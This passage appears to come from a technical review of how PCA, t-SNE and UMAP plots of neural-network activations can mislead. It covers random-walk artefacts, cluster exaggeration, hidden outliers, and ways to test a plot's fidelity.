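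Another remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, so that every unit has variance 1. The scale of a unit is partly arbitrary, so this is a choice about what counts as large. Because it rescales each unit separately, it may do little for a feature whose small variance is spread over hundreds of units. It also magnifies units that carry only noise. Lampinen and colleagues warn that ignoring variance altogether would introduce another large bias, because many components of a representation are noise.

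### Curves that PCA draws by itself

PCA can also produce striking shapes that don't reflect anything specific to the data. The clearest case is a random walk, a path that starts at zero and adds an independent random vector at each step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what PCA does to such a path when there are many more dimensions than steps.

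In a space with that many dimensions, independent random steps are nearly at right angles to each other. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between two positions on the path is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them. This makes the distances between positions practically the same for every long random walk of this kind. Those distances determine the PCA plot, apart from reflections, so the plots are practically the same too.

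For a walk of n steps, the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to

1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]),

which for large n is close to n²/(π²k²). The shares of variance thus fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. That series adds up to π²/6, so the share of the k-th component is

6 / (π²k²).

The first component has 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. Twelve components cover about 95%.

The position along component k at step t is proportional to cos(πkt/n)/k. The path crosses from one side to the other once along the first component, and goes across and back along the second. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the formula.

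The walk sets off in a new direction at every step, and nothing special happens in the middle. Someone who didn't know this would look at the PCA plot, which explains 76% of the variance, and see a smooth, almost two-dimensional process that turns around halfway.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared PCA plots of a random walk with plots of the weights of ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, during training. They recorded the weights at 1,500 consecutive steps early, midway and late in training. The plots from the middle of training looked almost the same as those of a random walk, except that the first component had more variance. They attribute the excess to drift, meaning that the weights keep moving in a consistent direction for long stretches. This difference was the informative part of the result, and a plot without a random walk for comparison would not have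 revealed it. The plots used weights rather than activations, but the algebra of PCA is the same for any table of numbers.

Similar shapes can appear without a random walk. Shinn (2023) gave the name "phantom oscillations" to wave-like components that PCA finds in data without waves. They can arise from smooth change over time or space, or from small misalignments between recordings of the same event. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, Dyer and Kording (2023) stress that very different data can have the same components. They give three datasets with identical principal components: a single cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

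A short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, a paper about recordings from brain cells, shows how misalignment creates a component. Suppose that every cell carries the same brief signal z(t), but cell i has its own strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its activity is then approximately

aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢ τᵢ z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the signal. Without the shifts, all the variation lies along one direction. With them, PCA finds another component that follows the slope, although there is still only one signal. The authors consider two of the components in their own data likely to be artefacts of this kind. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, a simulation of just six cells with identical bell-shaped activity and random time offsets gave a horseshoe in the plane of the first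 two components.

PCA ignores the order of the rows, so shuffling them doesn't change the plot. The curves arise when rows that are close in some order are similar and the similarity fades gradually with distance. We should therefore expect them when the rows are snapshots of one network at successive training steps, or successive tokens of a passage, since each token shares most of its context with the one before. Inputs along a scale, such as dates or temperatures, can also produce them. We have no such reason to expect them for photographs picked independently. The similarity also must not fade too quickly. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated random walks with a pull back towards the centre that removed 10% of the distance at each step, the curves were unrecognisable over 1,000 steps.

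A smooth curve can also reflect something real, and some curved arrangements have held up when researchers intervened on them. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) plots the vectors that a network trained on nuclear physics data assigned to different numbers of protons. It considers phantom oscillations as an explanation and argues that the patterns are richer than noise would produce. One pattern separates even numbers from odd ones, which is good evidence against a smoothness artefact because smoothness would put 50 right next to 51.

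### The case for PCA

The best argument for PCA is that we can predict these failures. De Bodt and colleagues consider its plots particularly easy to interpret. PCA has no random start and no number of neighbours to set, so the same data always give the same plot, apart from mirror images and ties between eigenvalues. We can add new inputs without moving the existing points. Anyone who has the weights behind an axis can also check whether a single unit dominates it.

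The explained variance, if a paper reports it, measures how much a PCA plot leaves out. For the characters that Lu and colleagues studied, a plot of three directions shows less than 70% of the variance in every model, and a reader couldn't tell how much less without the reported figure. Reporting the next few eigenvalues also helps, because they show whether the missing variance lies along one more direction worth plotting or is spread thinly over thousands.

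The percentage in a PCA plot's caption measures only how much distance the plot has lost. For the network that sorts cats from dogs, that loss would be 0.7%, but it would include everything that separates the network's activations for cats from its activations for dogs.

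## How t-SNE and UMAP place points, and the clusters they create or hide

t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point near its neighbours from the full space, so they often separate groups that overlap in a PCA plot. But the steps that separate the groups also discard most of the information about how large, how far apart and how distinct the groups are in the full space.

### How t-SNE measures closeness

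In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-SNE as an improvement on stochastic neighbour embedding, which Hinton and Roweis had published in 2002. It starts by turning distances in the full space into probabilities. Imagine that each point i picks one other point as its neighbour, and that nearer points are more likely picks. The probability that it picks j is

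p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points and the sum runs over all points except i. The numerator is a bell curve centred on point i, and σᵢ is its width. Suppose a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3. With a width of 1, their probabilities are 81%, 18% and 1%. With a width of 2, they are 49%, 33% and 18%.

The user doesn't choose the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses one number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width at each point that produces it. The perplexity of point i is 2 to the power H, where

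H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

is the entropy of its probabilities. If a point spreads its probability evenly over 30 others, its perplexity is 30, so the perplexity works as a soft count of neighbours. In the example, it is 1.7 with a width of 1 and 2.8 with a width of 2. Typical settings are between 5 and 50.

If the three distances were 10, 20 and 30, a width of 10 would give the same probabilities as a width of 1 did before. Points in sparse regions therefore get wider curves than points in crowded regions.

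The probabilities for a pair usually differ in the two directions, so t-SNE combines them:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n,

where n is the number of points. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula with outliers in mind. However remote a point is, its own probabilities still add up to 1, so its combined values add up to at least 1/2n and it keeps a definite place in the plot.

### From probabilities to dots

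t-SNE also needs a measure of closeness for the dots on the page. Using a bell curve here too leads to what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 2 has 1,024 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, but a disc of radius 2 has only four times the area of a disc of radius 1. If the data fill ten dimensions evenly, each point has about a thousand times as many others between distances 1 and 2 as it has within distance 1, and the plot has only three times as much area for them. Most of them have to go too far out, where each one pulls weakly on the dot in the middle. Together, these many weak pulls crush the dots into the centre and close the gaps between natural clusters.

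The solution was a curve that falls off more slowly than a bell curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + rᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + rₖₗ²)⁻¹,

where rᵢⱼ is the distance between two dots and the sum runs over all pairs. This is Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gave the method its "t". Because the curve has a heavier tail, t-SNE has to draw a moderately distant pair much farther apart to make q match p. If we compare only the numerators, a pair 1 width apart in the full space belongs 0.8 apart in the plot, a pair 2 widths apart belongs 2.5 apart, and a pair 3 widths apart belongs 9.4 apart. A threefold difference in distance becomes nearly a twelvefold one. Some of the white space between clusters in a t-SNE plot comes from this choice of curve.

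The program then moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

which is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. Since pᵢⱼ multiplies each term, drawing two true neighbours far apart costs a lot. Drawing two distant points close together costs little, and only because the q values must add up to 1, so a high value for this pair leaves less for others. Missing neighbours are thus more expensive than false ones.

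At each step, dot j pulls dot i closer or pushes it away with a force proportional to

(pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ) rᵢⱼ / (1 + rᵢⱼ²).

The p part pulls dots together and the q part pushes them apart. Only near neighbours attract each other noticeably, while every dot repels every other. The dots start as a tiny random cloud and settle where the forces balance. One dataset can have many such arrangements, which are called stationary points.

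In its first steps, t-SNE multiplies all the p values by a constant. Van der Maaten and Hinton call this early exaggeration. They used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, while Li and Mossel give 12 as the standard factor in practice. During these steps, attraction dominates, so natural clusters contract into tight groups with empty space around them. The groups can then move past each other easily, which helps t-SNE find a good overall arrangement.

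### What UMAP changes

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in *UMAP* (2018). It also balances attraction against repulsion, but it links each point i only to its k nearest neighbours. The link to neighbour j has the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. It then merges the two directions into a single weight, v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i)v(i|j).

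UMAP measures the closeness of two dots in the plot as 1/(1 + a r^(2b)), where r is the distance between them. This is t-SNE's curve if a and b are both 1, but unlike t-SNE, UMAP does not divide by a total over all pairs. Its cross-entropy objective penalises linked pairs that are far apart and unlinked pairs that are close together. To save time, UMAP calculates the repulsion for randomly sampled pairs instead of all pairs.

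According to de Bodt and colleagues, the main practical difference between t-SNE and UMAP is that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes clusters more compact and pronounced, while the exact weights on the links matter little. They compared the methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE emphasised smaller ones, such as individual countries. PCA gave a fuzzy cloud whose two axes captured less than 7% of the variance. Both t-SNE and UMAP showed meaningful topics that PCA missed, but how compact a topic looked depended on the method as well as the data.

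### The size and position of clusters

Suppose a dataset has two clusters of 500 points each, very far apart, and one is a copy of the other magnified ten times. t-SNE gives each point in the magnified cluster a width ten times that of its counterpart. The probabilities within the two clusters are then identical, and those between the clusters are practically zero. The probabilities therefore contain no information about which cluster is bigger, so t-SNE will draw both at about the same size. The same is true of UMAP, because ρᵢ and σᵢ both grow tenfold.

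A cluster's plotted size mainly reflects how many points it contains. Each dot needs room for about as many close neighbours as the perplexity, so a cluster with more points usually covers more of the page.

UMAP evens out differences in density by design. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) lists three basic assumptions of UMAP, one of which is that the data are spread uniformly over a curved surface. When real data are denser in some places than in others, UMAP adjusts its local measure of distance until the difference largely disappears. A class that looks tight in a standard UMAP plot is therefore little or no evidence that the network represents it tightly. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021), in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*, describe a variant called DensMAP that is meant to preserve density.

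The distances between clusters are unreliable for a similar reason. If one cluster is 10 widths from a point and another is 20 widths away, the bell curve gives them weights of about 10⁻²² and 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are effectively zero, so neither cluster attracts the point and only the general repulsion remains. Where the clusters end up then depends largely on where their dots started. De Bodt and colleagues note that modern programs benefit from an informative starting arrangement. A common choice is a PCA plot, and the final picture then inherits much of PCA's large-scale layout, as well as its omissions.

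In de Bodt and colleagues' plots of 23,800 mouse brain cells, the PCA plot clearly showed three major classes: inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neuronal cells. The t-SNE and UMAP plots showed around a dozen well-separated families of cells, with no indication of which belonged to the same class. The relative position of two clusters can still carry information when they are close enough to share neighbours, because attraction then acts between them.

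### Gaps in data that have none

Neighbour embeddings can also break up continuous data. When Li and Mossel ran t-SNE on 1,000 random points from a circle, with almost default settings, it drew an open curve, so points on either side of the cut were no longer neighbours in the plot. An unsigned notebook, *When and How Dimensionality Reduction Fails*, applied t-SNE to 2,000 noisy points spread evenly over a sphere. The plots split the points into separate clusters whose size depended heavily on the perplexity, although neighbourhoods within the clusters were mostly correct.

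That demonstration is informal, but de Bodt and colleagues saw something similar in real data. They plotted 20,300 cells from primate brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that researchers had grown for up to 120 days. The cells follow a continuous path of development. Laplacian eigenmaps, an older method that also starts from links between neighbours, showed this path along its first axis, but UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters. They also warn that in plots of 3,450 human genomes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster rather than between two.

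### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, examined what a plot with clear clusters implies about the full space. To measure how distinct the clusters are, they used the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is

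(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the dataset is the average over all points. It is close to 1 if the groups are small and far apart, and 0 if points are no closer to their own group than to the next one. It is negative if they are closer to the other group.

Take two groups in which squared distances are 1 within a group and 9 between groups. Then a is 1, b is 3 and the silhouette score is 0.67. Now add 99 to every squared distance. The squared distances become 100 and 108, the distances are 10 and 10.39, and the score falls to 0.04. Yet t-SNE has exactly the same possible plots for both datasets. The proof takes two lines:

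1. Adding C to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels.
2. Every width therefore gives the same probabilities as before, so the same widths produce the chosen perplexity and t-SNE minimises the same function.

Giving each point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all others, produces such a shift. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two of these coordinates, which adds C to their squared distance. The counterpart in a neural network would be inputs that share their class's features but also each have many features of their own.

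Theorem 3 in the paper extends this to any dataset divided into groups of at least two points. For any factor ε above 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset with exactly the same stationary t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but with a silhouette score ε times the original. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with almost no separation in the full space. Bergam and colleagues proved equivalent results for two other common measures of cluster strength. They also built an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells with 50 numbers each. The impostor had much weaker clusters, but its t-SNE plot was hard to tell apart from the original's.

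UMAP gave a similar picture for the cells and their impostor, although the clusters changed places. This fits its formula, in which subtracting ρᵢ removes any constant added to the distances but does not exactly remove one added to their squares. Running PCA before t-SNE, as many people do, also breaks the exact equality. But in tests on 1,000 points from two clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

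These examples don't show that t-SNE created the groups. Adding a constant does not change the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbours in the impostor as in the original. The plot can correctly show which points are nearest, but it doesn't show how much nearer they are than the rest.

That becomes a serious problem when all distances are almost equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data. If we add 799 to the squared distances in the example, they become 800 and 808, and t-SNE still produces the same plots of two groups. We can build a second dataset with the same two squared distances by dividing the points into two groups differently. Every squared distance is then within about 1% of its counterpart in the first dataset, but the plot shows different groups.

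Theorem 5 extends this to any two stationary plots that t-SNE can produce for the same number of points. For any tolerance, however small, there are two datasets, one for each plot, whose corresponding squared distances agree within that tolerance. In a demonstration with 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances by at most 1% and got strikingly different plots. UMAP was also extremely unstable on the same data. Bergam and colleagues chose the changes deliberately, so we shouldn't expect ordinary measurement noise to produce equally neat groups. But someone who sees only the plot can't tell whether the squared distances differ by 1% or by a factor of nine.

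### When ignoring a constant helps

t-SNE's insensitivity to a constant shift can also be useful. Suppose the two original groups, with squared distances of 1 and 9, also have 4,950 coordinates that contain nothing but independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise adds about 99 to each squared distance, give or take 2. The silhouette score in the full space is then about 0.04, although the groups are as distinct as before in the coordinates that matter. A plot with two clear clusters would be the better description.

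Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, which Lee and Verleysen had studied earlier. When they raised the number of dimensions from 250 to 4,000 in a test on two clusters, the distances became more alike, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed. De Bodt and colleagues see this as the main advantage of neighbour embeddings over methods that try to preserve every distance, which tend to produce a featureless cloud when all distances are similar.

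t-SNE may therefore have filtered out noise or exaggerated a small difference, depending on what the constant consists of. We usually don't know this for activation vectors. The coordinates that make two cats almost as different as a cat and a dog could be noise or could encode details of each photograph that later layers use.

Mathematical guarantees also exist that t-SNE shows clusters present in the data. Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 that it separates roughly spherical clusters if they are far enough apart. Linderman and Steinerberger showed in 2019 that such clusters contract exponentially fast during early exaggeration, down to a size that depends on how well separated the data were. They gave only a heuristic argument that the contracted clusters don't overlap. Li and Mossel point out that both results concern the early exaggeration phase and use an exaggeration factor that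 grows with the number of points instead of the usual 12.

The guarantee from Arora and colleagues requires only a small separation between clusters. For round clusters with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d dimensions, the centres need to be about d^(1/4) apart, up to constants and logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors, the distance is 8 in 4,096 dimensions. Two points in the same cluster are then typically 90.5 apart, and two points in different clusters are typically 90.9 apart. On these figures, the guarantee covers data with a silhouette score of about 0.004. It is therefore compatible with Theorem 3, and in a sense both describe the same property, which is that t-SNE can detect a very weak separation and can draw it just like a strong one.

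The original experiments are good evidence that t-SNE can find real groups. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and the ten digits separated almost perfectly although t-SNE had no access to the labels. They then tested a version that used all 60,000 images to calculate the probabilities. When they gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour in the plot, 5.13% of the labels were wrong, compared with 5.75% when they used the nearest neighbour among the original 784-pixel images, so the plot had lost nothing important for this purpose. In a plot of photographs of 40 people, some people's photographs split into two clusters, usually because of real differences in the direction they faced, their expression or whether they wore glasses.

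t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues cite work from 2021 by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE didn't show faithfully even after reasonable tuning. These datasets did not meet the conditions of Arora and colleagues' theorem.

### One point in the middle

Adding a single point can hide two clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two round clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. They then added one point at the average position of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. By contrast, PCA clearly showed the new point in the centre.

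If each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points in the same cluster are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the cluster's centre. Each point is also not much farther than that from the average of the whole dataset, unless the clusters are very far apart. A point added at that average is therefore the nearest neighbour of most of the others. It takes probability away from neighbours within the same cluster, and the dots from both clusters move towards it.

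A lower perplexity makes this worse because more of each point's probability goes to its nearest neighbour, and at a perplexity of 1 all of it does. Theorem 7 covers this extreme case with two datasets, one with a silhouette score of 0 for every possible grouping and the other with a score of 0.42 for two groups. Once one central point is added, t-SNE has the same objective for both. The damage also occurred with more usual settings, in tests with 1,000 and 5,000 points. A researcher could cause it accidentally by adding the average activation vector to the table as a landmark before running t-SNE.

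Bergam and colleagues ran a similar test on vectors from a language model, using RoBERTa to represent 2,225 BBC News articles as lists of 1,024 numbers. The articles cover business, entertainment, politics, sport and technology, and t-SNE grouped them by topic. They then added 220 artificial points, made by averaging a central position in the data with ten randomly chosen articles. This roughly halved the plot's silhouette score by topic for the original articles.

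UMAP's response was more varied than t-SNE's. For 1,000 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a single central point had less effect on UMAP than on t-SNE, but several such points could change the clusters' shapes considerably.

### Outliers that look ordinary

Bergam and colleagues also added 1,100 outliers far from the BBC articles, about half as many as there were articles. The topic clusters in the t-SNE plot remained intact, but t-SNE achieved this by absorbing the outliers into them.

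Theorem 9 limits how remote an outlier can look in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues measure remoteness by the widest empty strip that separates the outlier from all the other points. They divide the strip's width by the largest distance between any two of those other points, or by 1 if that distance is smaller than 1. In any stationary t-SNE plot, this ratio is at most 3.266, plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows. The limit doesn't depend on the data, so it holds even if the ratio in the full space is a million. In practice, the ratio in t-SNE plots seldom exceeded 0.2, and it was 0 for some outliers, which ended up surrounded by other points.

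The formula that van der Maaten and Hinton chose to give outliers a definite place also pulls them toward the other points. An outlier's own probabilities add up to 1 however far it is from the rest of the data, so its total p value never falls below 1/2n. Its total q value shrinks as its dot moves away from the others on the plot, and the repulsion shrinks with it, so beyond a certain distance the attraction is always stronger than the repulsion.

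Anyone who uses these plots to look for unusual cases may therefore miss them. Bergam and colleagues sampled 5,050 transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, from a dataset of 284,807 financial transactions that included 492 frauds. Each transaction was described by 30 numbers. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in with ordinary transactions. Bergam and colleagues conclude that t-SNE is the wrong tool for detecting outliers. By the same argument, an input that produces very unusual activations might look unremarkable in a t-SNE plot of a hidden layer.

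UMAP also hid remote points. It tended to place them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often left them at the edge. On the BBC articles, UMAP's placement could make the clusters less clear. A plausible reason for this placement is that UMAP gives every point's nearest neighbour a weight of 1 regardless of distance. PCA's sensitivity to outliers can also be a problem. When Bergam and colleagues added outliers to two clusters, the outliers dominated the PCA plot.

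### When the best plot is a single spot

A dataset can have many stationary plots, and Li and Mossel show that the one with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence can be the least informative. If more than three points are all equally far apart, all the p values are equal, whatever the widths. Putting every dot on the same spot makes all the q values equal too, so the divergence is zero, the lowest possible value. Any other plot with zero divergence would need more than three separate, equidistant dots, which is impossible in a plane. The best plot of these points, according to t-SNE's objective, is therefore a single spot. The same happens with any data if the perplexity is n − 1 or higher, because each point then has to spread its probability evenly over all the others.

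Their Theorem 1.4 extends this to random points on a high-dimensional sphere, which are almost equidistant. As the numbers of points and dimensions grow together, the best plot puts nearly all the points in a disc whose radius shrinks towards zero. The theorem assumes that every point has the same fixed width, so it doesn't directly cover normal use of t-SNE. With a perplexity of 30, the program shrinks the widths until even small differences in distance matter, which counteracts the collapse.

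There seems to be a conflict between this theorem and the guarantee that t-SNE separates clusters. Li and Mossel constructed an example to which both should apply. They took random points on a sphere and removed those near the equator, which leaves two caps. The best plot still collapses, but Arora and colleagues' result suggests that t-SNE should separate the caps. Li and Mossel offer three ways to reconcile the two, which are not mutually exclusive:

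1. Both are true at different scales. All the dots are very close together, but if we zoom in, the two caps form separate groups. Plotting software normally zooms in automatically, so the reader wouldn't notice the collapse.
2. t-SNE separates the caps during early exaggeration, which is the phase that the guarantee covers, and then loses the separation in the remaining steps.
3. The program never reaches the best plot. It settles at another stationary point, which has a higher divergence but happens to be more useful.

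Their experiments mainly support the explanation based on scale. With 1,000 points from the two caps in 20 dimensions, t-SNE drew the caps as separate groups but failed to capture the structure within each. With points from a whole sphere, the final plot was smaller when the data had 100,000 dimensions than when it had 20, as the theorem predicts. The plots also changed a lot after early exaggeration ended, and the clusters became looser, so the later steps may do some damage too.

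The experiments do not rule out that useful t-SNE plots depend on the program failing to find the plot with the lowest divergence. Li and Mossel suggest that, if so, t-SNE's objective might be a poor one, even though the program often gives good results. A low divergence does not prove that a plot is faithful, since for equidistant points the plot with the lowest possible divergence puts all the dots in one place.

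## How to test whether a given plot can be trusted

Anyone who still has the activation vectors can compare them directly with the plot. It also helps to redraw the plot with other random seeds and settings, and to make the same kind of plot from data that contain no clusters.

### Four measures of fidelity

The simplest measure is neighbour recall. For each point, we find its k nearest neighbours in the full space and calculate what share of them are also among its k nearest neighbours in the plot. Recall is the average of this share over all points.

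Recall treats a near miss and a gross error alike. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours more heavily the farther away they really are:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k).

The inner sum runs over the false neighbours j of point i, and rᵢⱼ is j's rank when all the other points are sorted by their distance from i in the full space. The factor in front makes the worst possible score 0 if k is less than half of n. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, with rᵢⱼ as j's rank by distance in the plot.

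Rank correlation uses the distances between all pairs of points, not just between neighbours. We rank the pairs by distance in the full space, rank them again by distance in the plot, and correlate the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a table has 101 rows, so each point has 100 possible neighbours, and k is 10. The ten dots nearest to one cat photograph in the plot rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 20 and 58 by distance in the full space. Seven of them are true neighbours, so recall for this point is 70%. The three false neighbours exceed rank 10 by 2, 10 and 48, for a total of 60. The largest possible total is 855, reached if the plot puts the ten farthest points nearest. Trustworthiness for this point is 1 − 60/855, or 0.93. The missing neighbours rank 6, 8 and 10 in the full space. If they rank 11, 13 and 15 in the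 plot, they exceed rank 10 by 1, 3 and 5, and continuity is 1 − 9/855, or 0.99. Rank correlation needs all 5,050 pairs, so we can't calculate it from one point.

It is useful to compare these values with what we would get on average by scattering the dots at random:

| Measure | This point | Random dots |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour recall | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Continuity | 0.99 | 0.52 |

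A trustworthiness of 0.5 is no better than chance. In a large dataset, a plot can score close to 1 and still have a recall of 0. For example, if there are 10,000 points and the ten nearest to a given point in the plot are its 101st to 110th nearest neighbours in the original data, that point's recall is 0 but its trustworthiness is 0.99. Such a plot may still be useful for finding broad groups, since the 110th nearest of 9,999 points may well belong to the same group, but it can't show which input the network represents as most similar.

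### Errors that these measures miss

None of the four measures can detect that a plot exaggerates its clusters, because they use only the order of the distances in the full space. Adding a constant to every squared distance in that space can weaken the clusters without changing this order or the plots t-SNE can produce, so the same plot gets the same four scores whether the clusters are strong or barely present. To detect the exaggeration, we have to calculate the silhouette score in both the full space and the plot. Stress also helps, because it measures how much the distances themselves differ between the two, usually after rescaling the plot to fit as well as possible.

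Rank correlation can be high even when the plot gets nearly every close neighbour wrong. A plot of 2,000 images has 1,999,000 pairs of points, and at most 20,000 of them (1%) pair a point with one of its ten nearest neighbours, so most of the score comes from pairs that are far apart. Recall has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure where the clusters lie relative to each other.

De Bodt and colleagues calculated the recall of ten nearest neighbours and the correlation of distances for six methods on four datasets. t-SNE had the best recall, while PCA and multidimensional scaling had the best correlation. Yet they describe the multidimensional scaling plot of the Wikipedia paragraphs as a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. They argue that the measures are good for comparing methods, but that a single value is hard to interpret because we usually don't know the best score any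 plot of the same data could achieve. For example, a recall of 30% might be poor for one dataset but close to the best possible for another.

The scores also depend on which vectors we compare the plot with. Ning and colleagues, for example, shortened LLaMA vectors with PCA before running UMAP on them. Recall measured against the shortened vectors would not count any neighbours lost in the PCA step.

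All four scores describe the plot as a whole, so a good average can hide a region where most of the neighbours are false. Colouring each point by its own recall is an easy way to find such regions.

### Repeating the plot with other seeds and settings

t-SNE and UMAP make random choices, which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs may differ only by a rotation or a mirror image, which doesn't matter. To compare them, we centre both plots and then turn or flip one of them until corresponding dots lie as close together as possible. This is called Procrustes alignment. If yᵢ and y′ᵢ are the two positions of point i after alignment, the remaining difference is

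√(Σ‖yᵢ − y′ᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ‖²),

or roughly how far a typical dot has moved as a fraction of its distance from the centre. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, measured it for a variant of t-SNE that starts from a network of links, such as citations between papers. With random starting positions, the difference between seeds was roughly 17–27%.

Changing a setting is harder to interpret. If a cluster splits when we change the perplexity, t-SNE may have arranged much the same neighbourhoods differently, or the new perplexity may have changed which points count as neighbours. Wang and colleagues started every run from the same positions with the same seed, so that only the setting they were studying differed. They also scored how well each layout preserved the neighbours, since two plots can look different and preserve them equally well. The effect varied a lot between their six datasets.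 As they raised the setting, some layouts kept changing, while others soon settled or hardly changed at all. A setting that made no difference on one dataset may therefore matter on another.

In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly with its default settings on 31 datasets. They made 1,000 plots of each dataset that had fewer than 100,000 points, and fewer plots of the larger ones. The plots differed much more between runs for some datasets than for others. For one artificial dataset of circles, the number of visible clusters changed between runs, so two people using the same settings could have disagreed about how many clusters the data contain.

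Nylund and colleagues propose using an ensemble, a set of runs that they display together or combine. The simplest version aligns all the runs and puts each dot at its median position. On the circles, this showed the real clusters in the data without anyone having to pick a favourable run. Median plots scored about as well as single runs on most measures of fidelity. Other displays draw an ellipse around each dot to show how much its position varied between runs, or print several runs side by side. Nylund and colleagues have not yet tested whether readers draw better conclusions from any of these displays.

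Repeating a plot on the same sample can make someone more confident in a pattern that is only noise. When Nylund and colleagues sampled points from a single round cloud in three dimensions, the median of 1,000 UMAP plots was almost identical to one run, but the plots showed denser and sparser areas that were not features of the cloud. All the runs used the same sample, so they presumably reproduced the same accidental gaps.

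To catch such patterns, Nylund and colleagues added random noise to the data or left out some of the points before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false structure and had little effect on the average scores. With more noise, or with subsampling, the ensembles got worse at preserving close neighbours but often better at preserving the large-scale arrangement. Noise can also erase real detail, so a pattern that disappears at 50% noise may still be real.

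### Comparing the plot with structureless data

A more direct test is to make data that lack the structure in question and plot them in exactly the same way. There are two common ways to do this with a table of activations:

- We can shuffle each column separately. Every unit keeps its own set of values, but the relationships between units disappear.
- We can draw random points from a single bell-shaped cloud that has the same averages and the same covariance matrix as the real table. Units still rise and fall together as before, but there are no separate clusters.

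The bell-shaped cloud is usually the better comparison for clusters. Almost any real layer has correlated units, so its plot will differ from a plot of shuffled columns even if the layer contains no clusters. But many layers replace negative sums with zero, whereas the cloud has negative values, and this could make the plots differ even without clusters.

To turn this into a statistical test, we choose a number that describes the pattern and calculate it for the real plot and for 99 plots of structureless data. For clusters, the number could be the silhouette score of the groups that a fixed clustering program finds in the plot. If the real data were equally structureless, their score would be the highest of the 100 only about 1% of the time. A researcher who tries 20 settings and keeps the plot with the clearest gap must do the same for each of the 99 artificial datasets, because the best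 of 20 plots will often show a gap by luck.

Passing the test rules out only the kind of structureless data we used for comparison. For example, activations that lie along a curve differ from a bell-shaped cloud, but t-SNE may cut the curve into pieces that look like clusters. The plot would then pass the test even though the clusters aren't real.

### Scores for individual dots

Ensembles and artificial data mostly test the plot as a whole, but often we want to know whether to trust the position of a single point. Liu, Ma and Zhong proposed two scores for this in 2025. They treat t-SNE or UMAP as a rule that could place any new input on the existing plot, and look for discontinuities, where a small change in the activation vector makes the point jump. They found two kinds of jump, one that exaggerates the separation between clusters and one that creates small spurious groups.

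The perturbation score is high if a modest change to one point's activation vector moves its dot a long way. Such a dot may have landed in one cluster even though its activation vector lies between two, like the people with parents from different continents in the genome plots. The singularity score measures how sensitive the dot's position is to extremely small changes in the vector, and helps find spurious groups.

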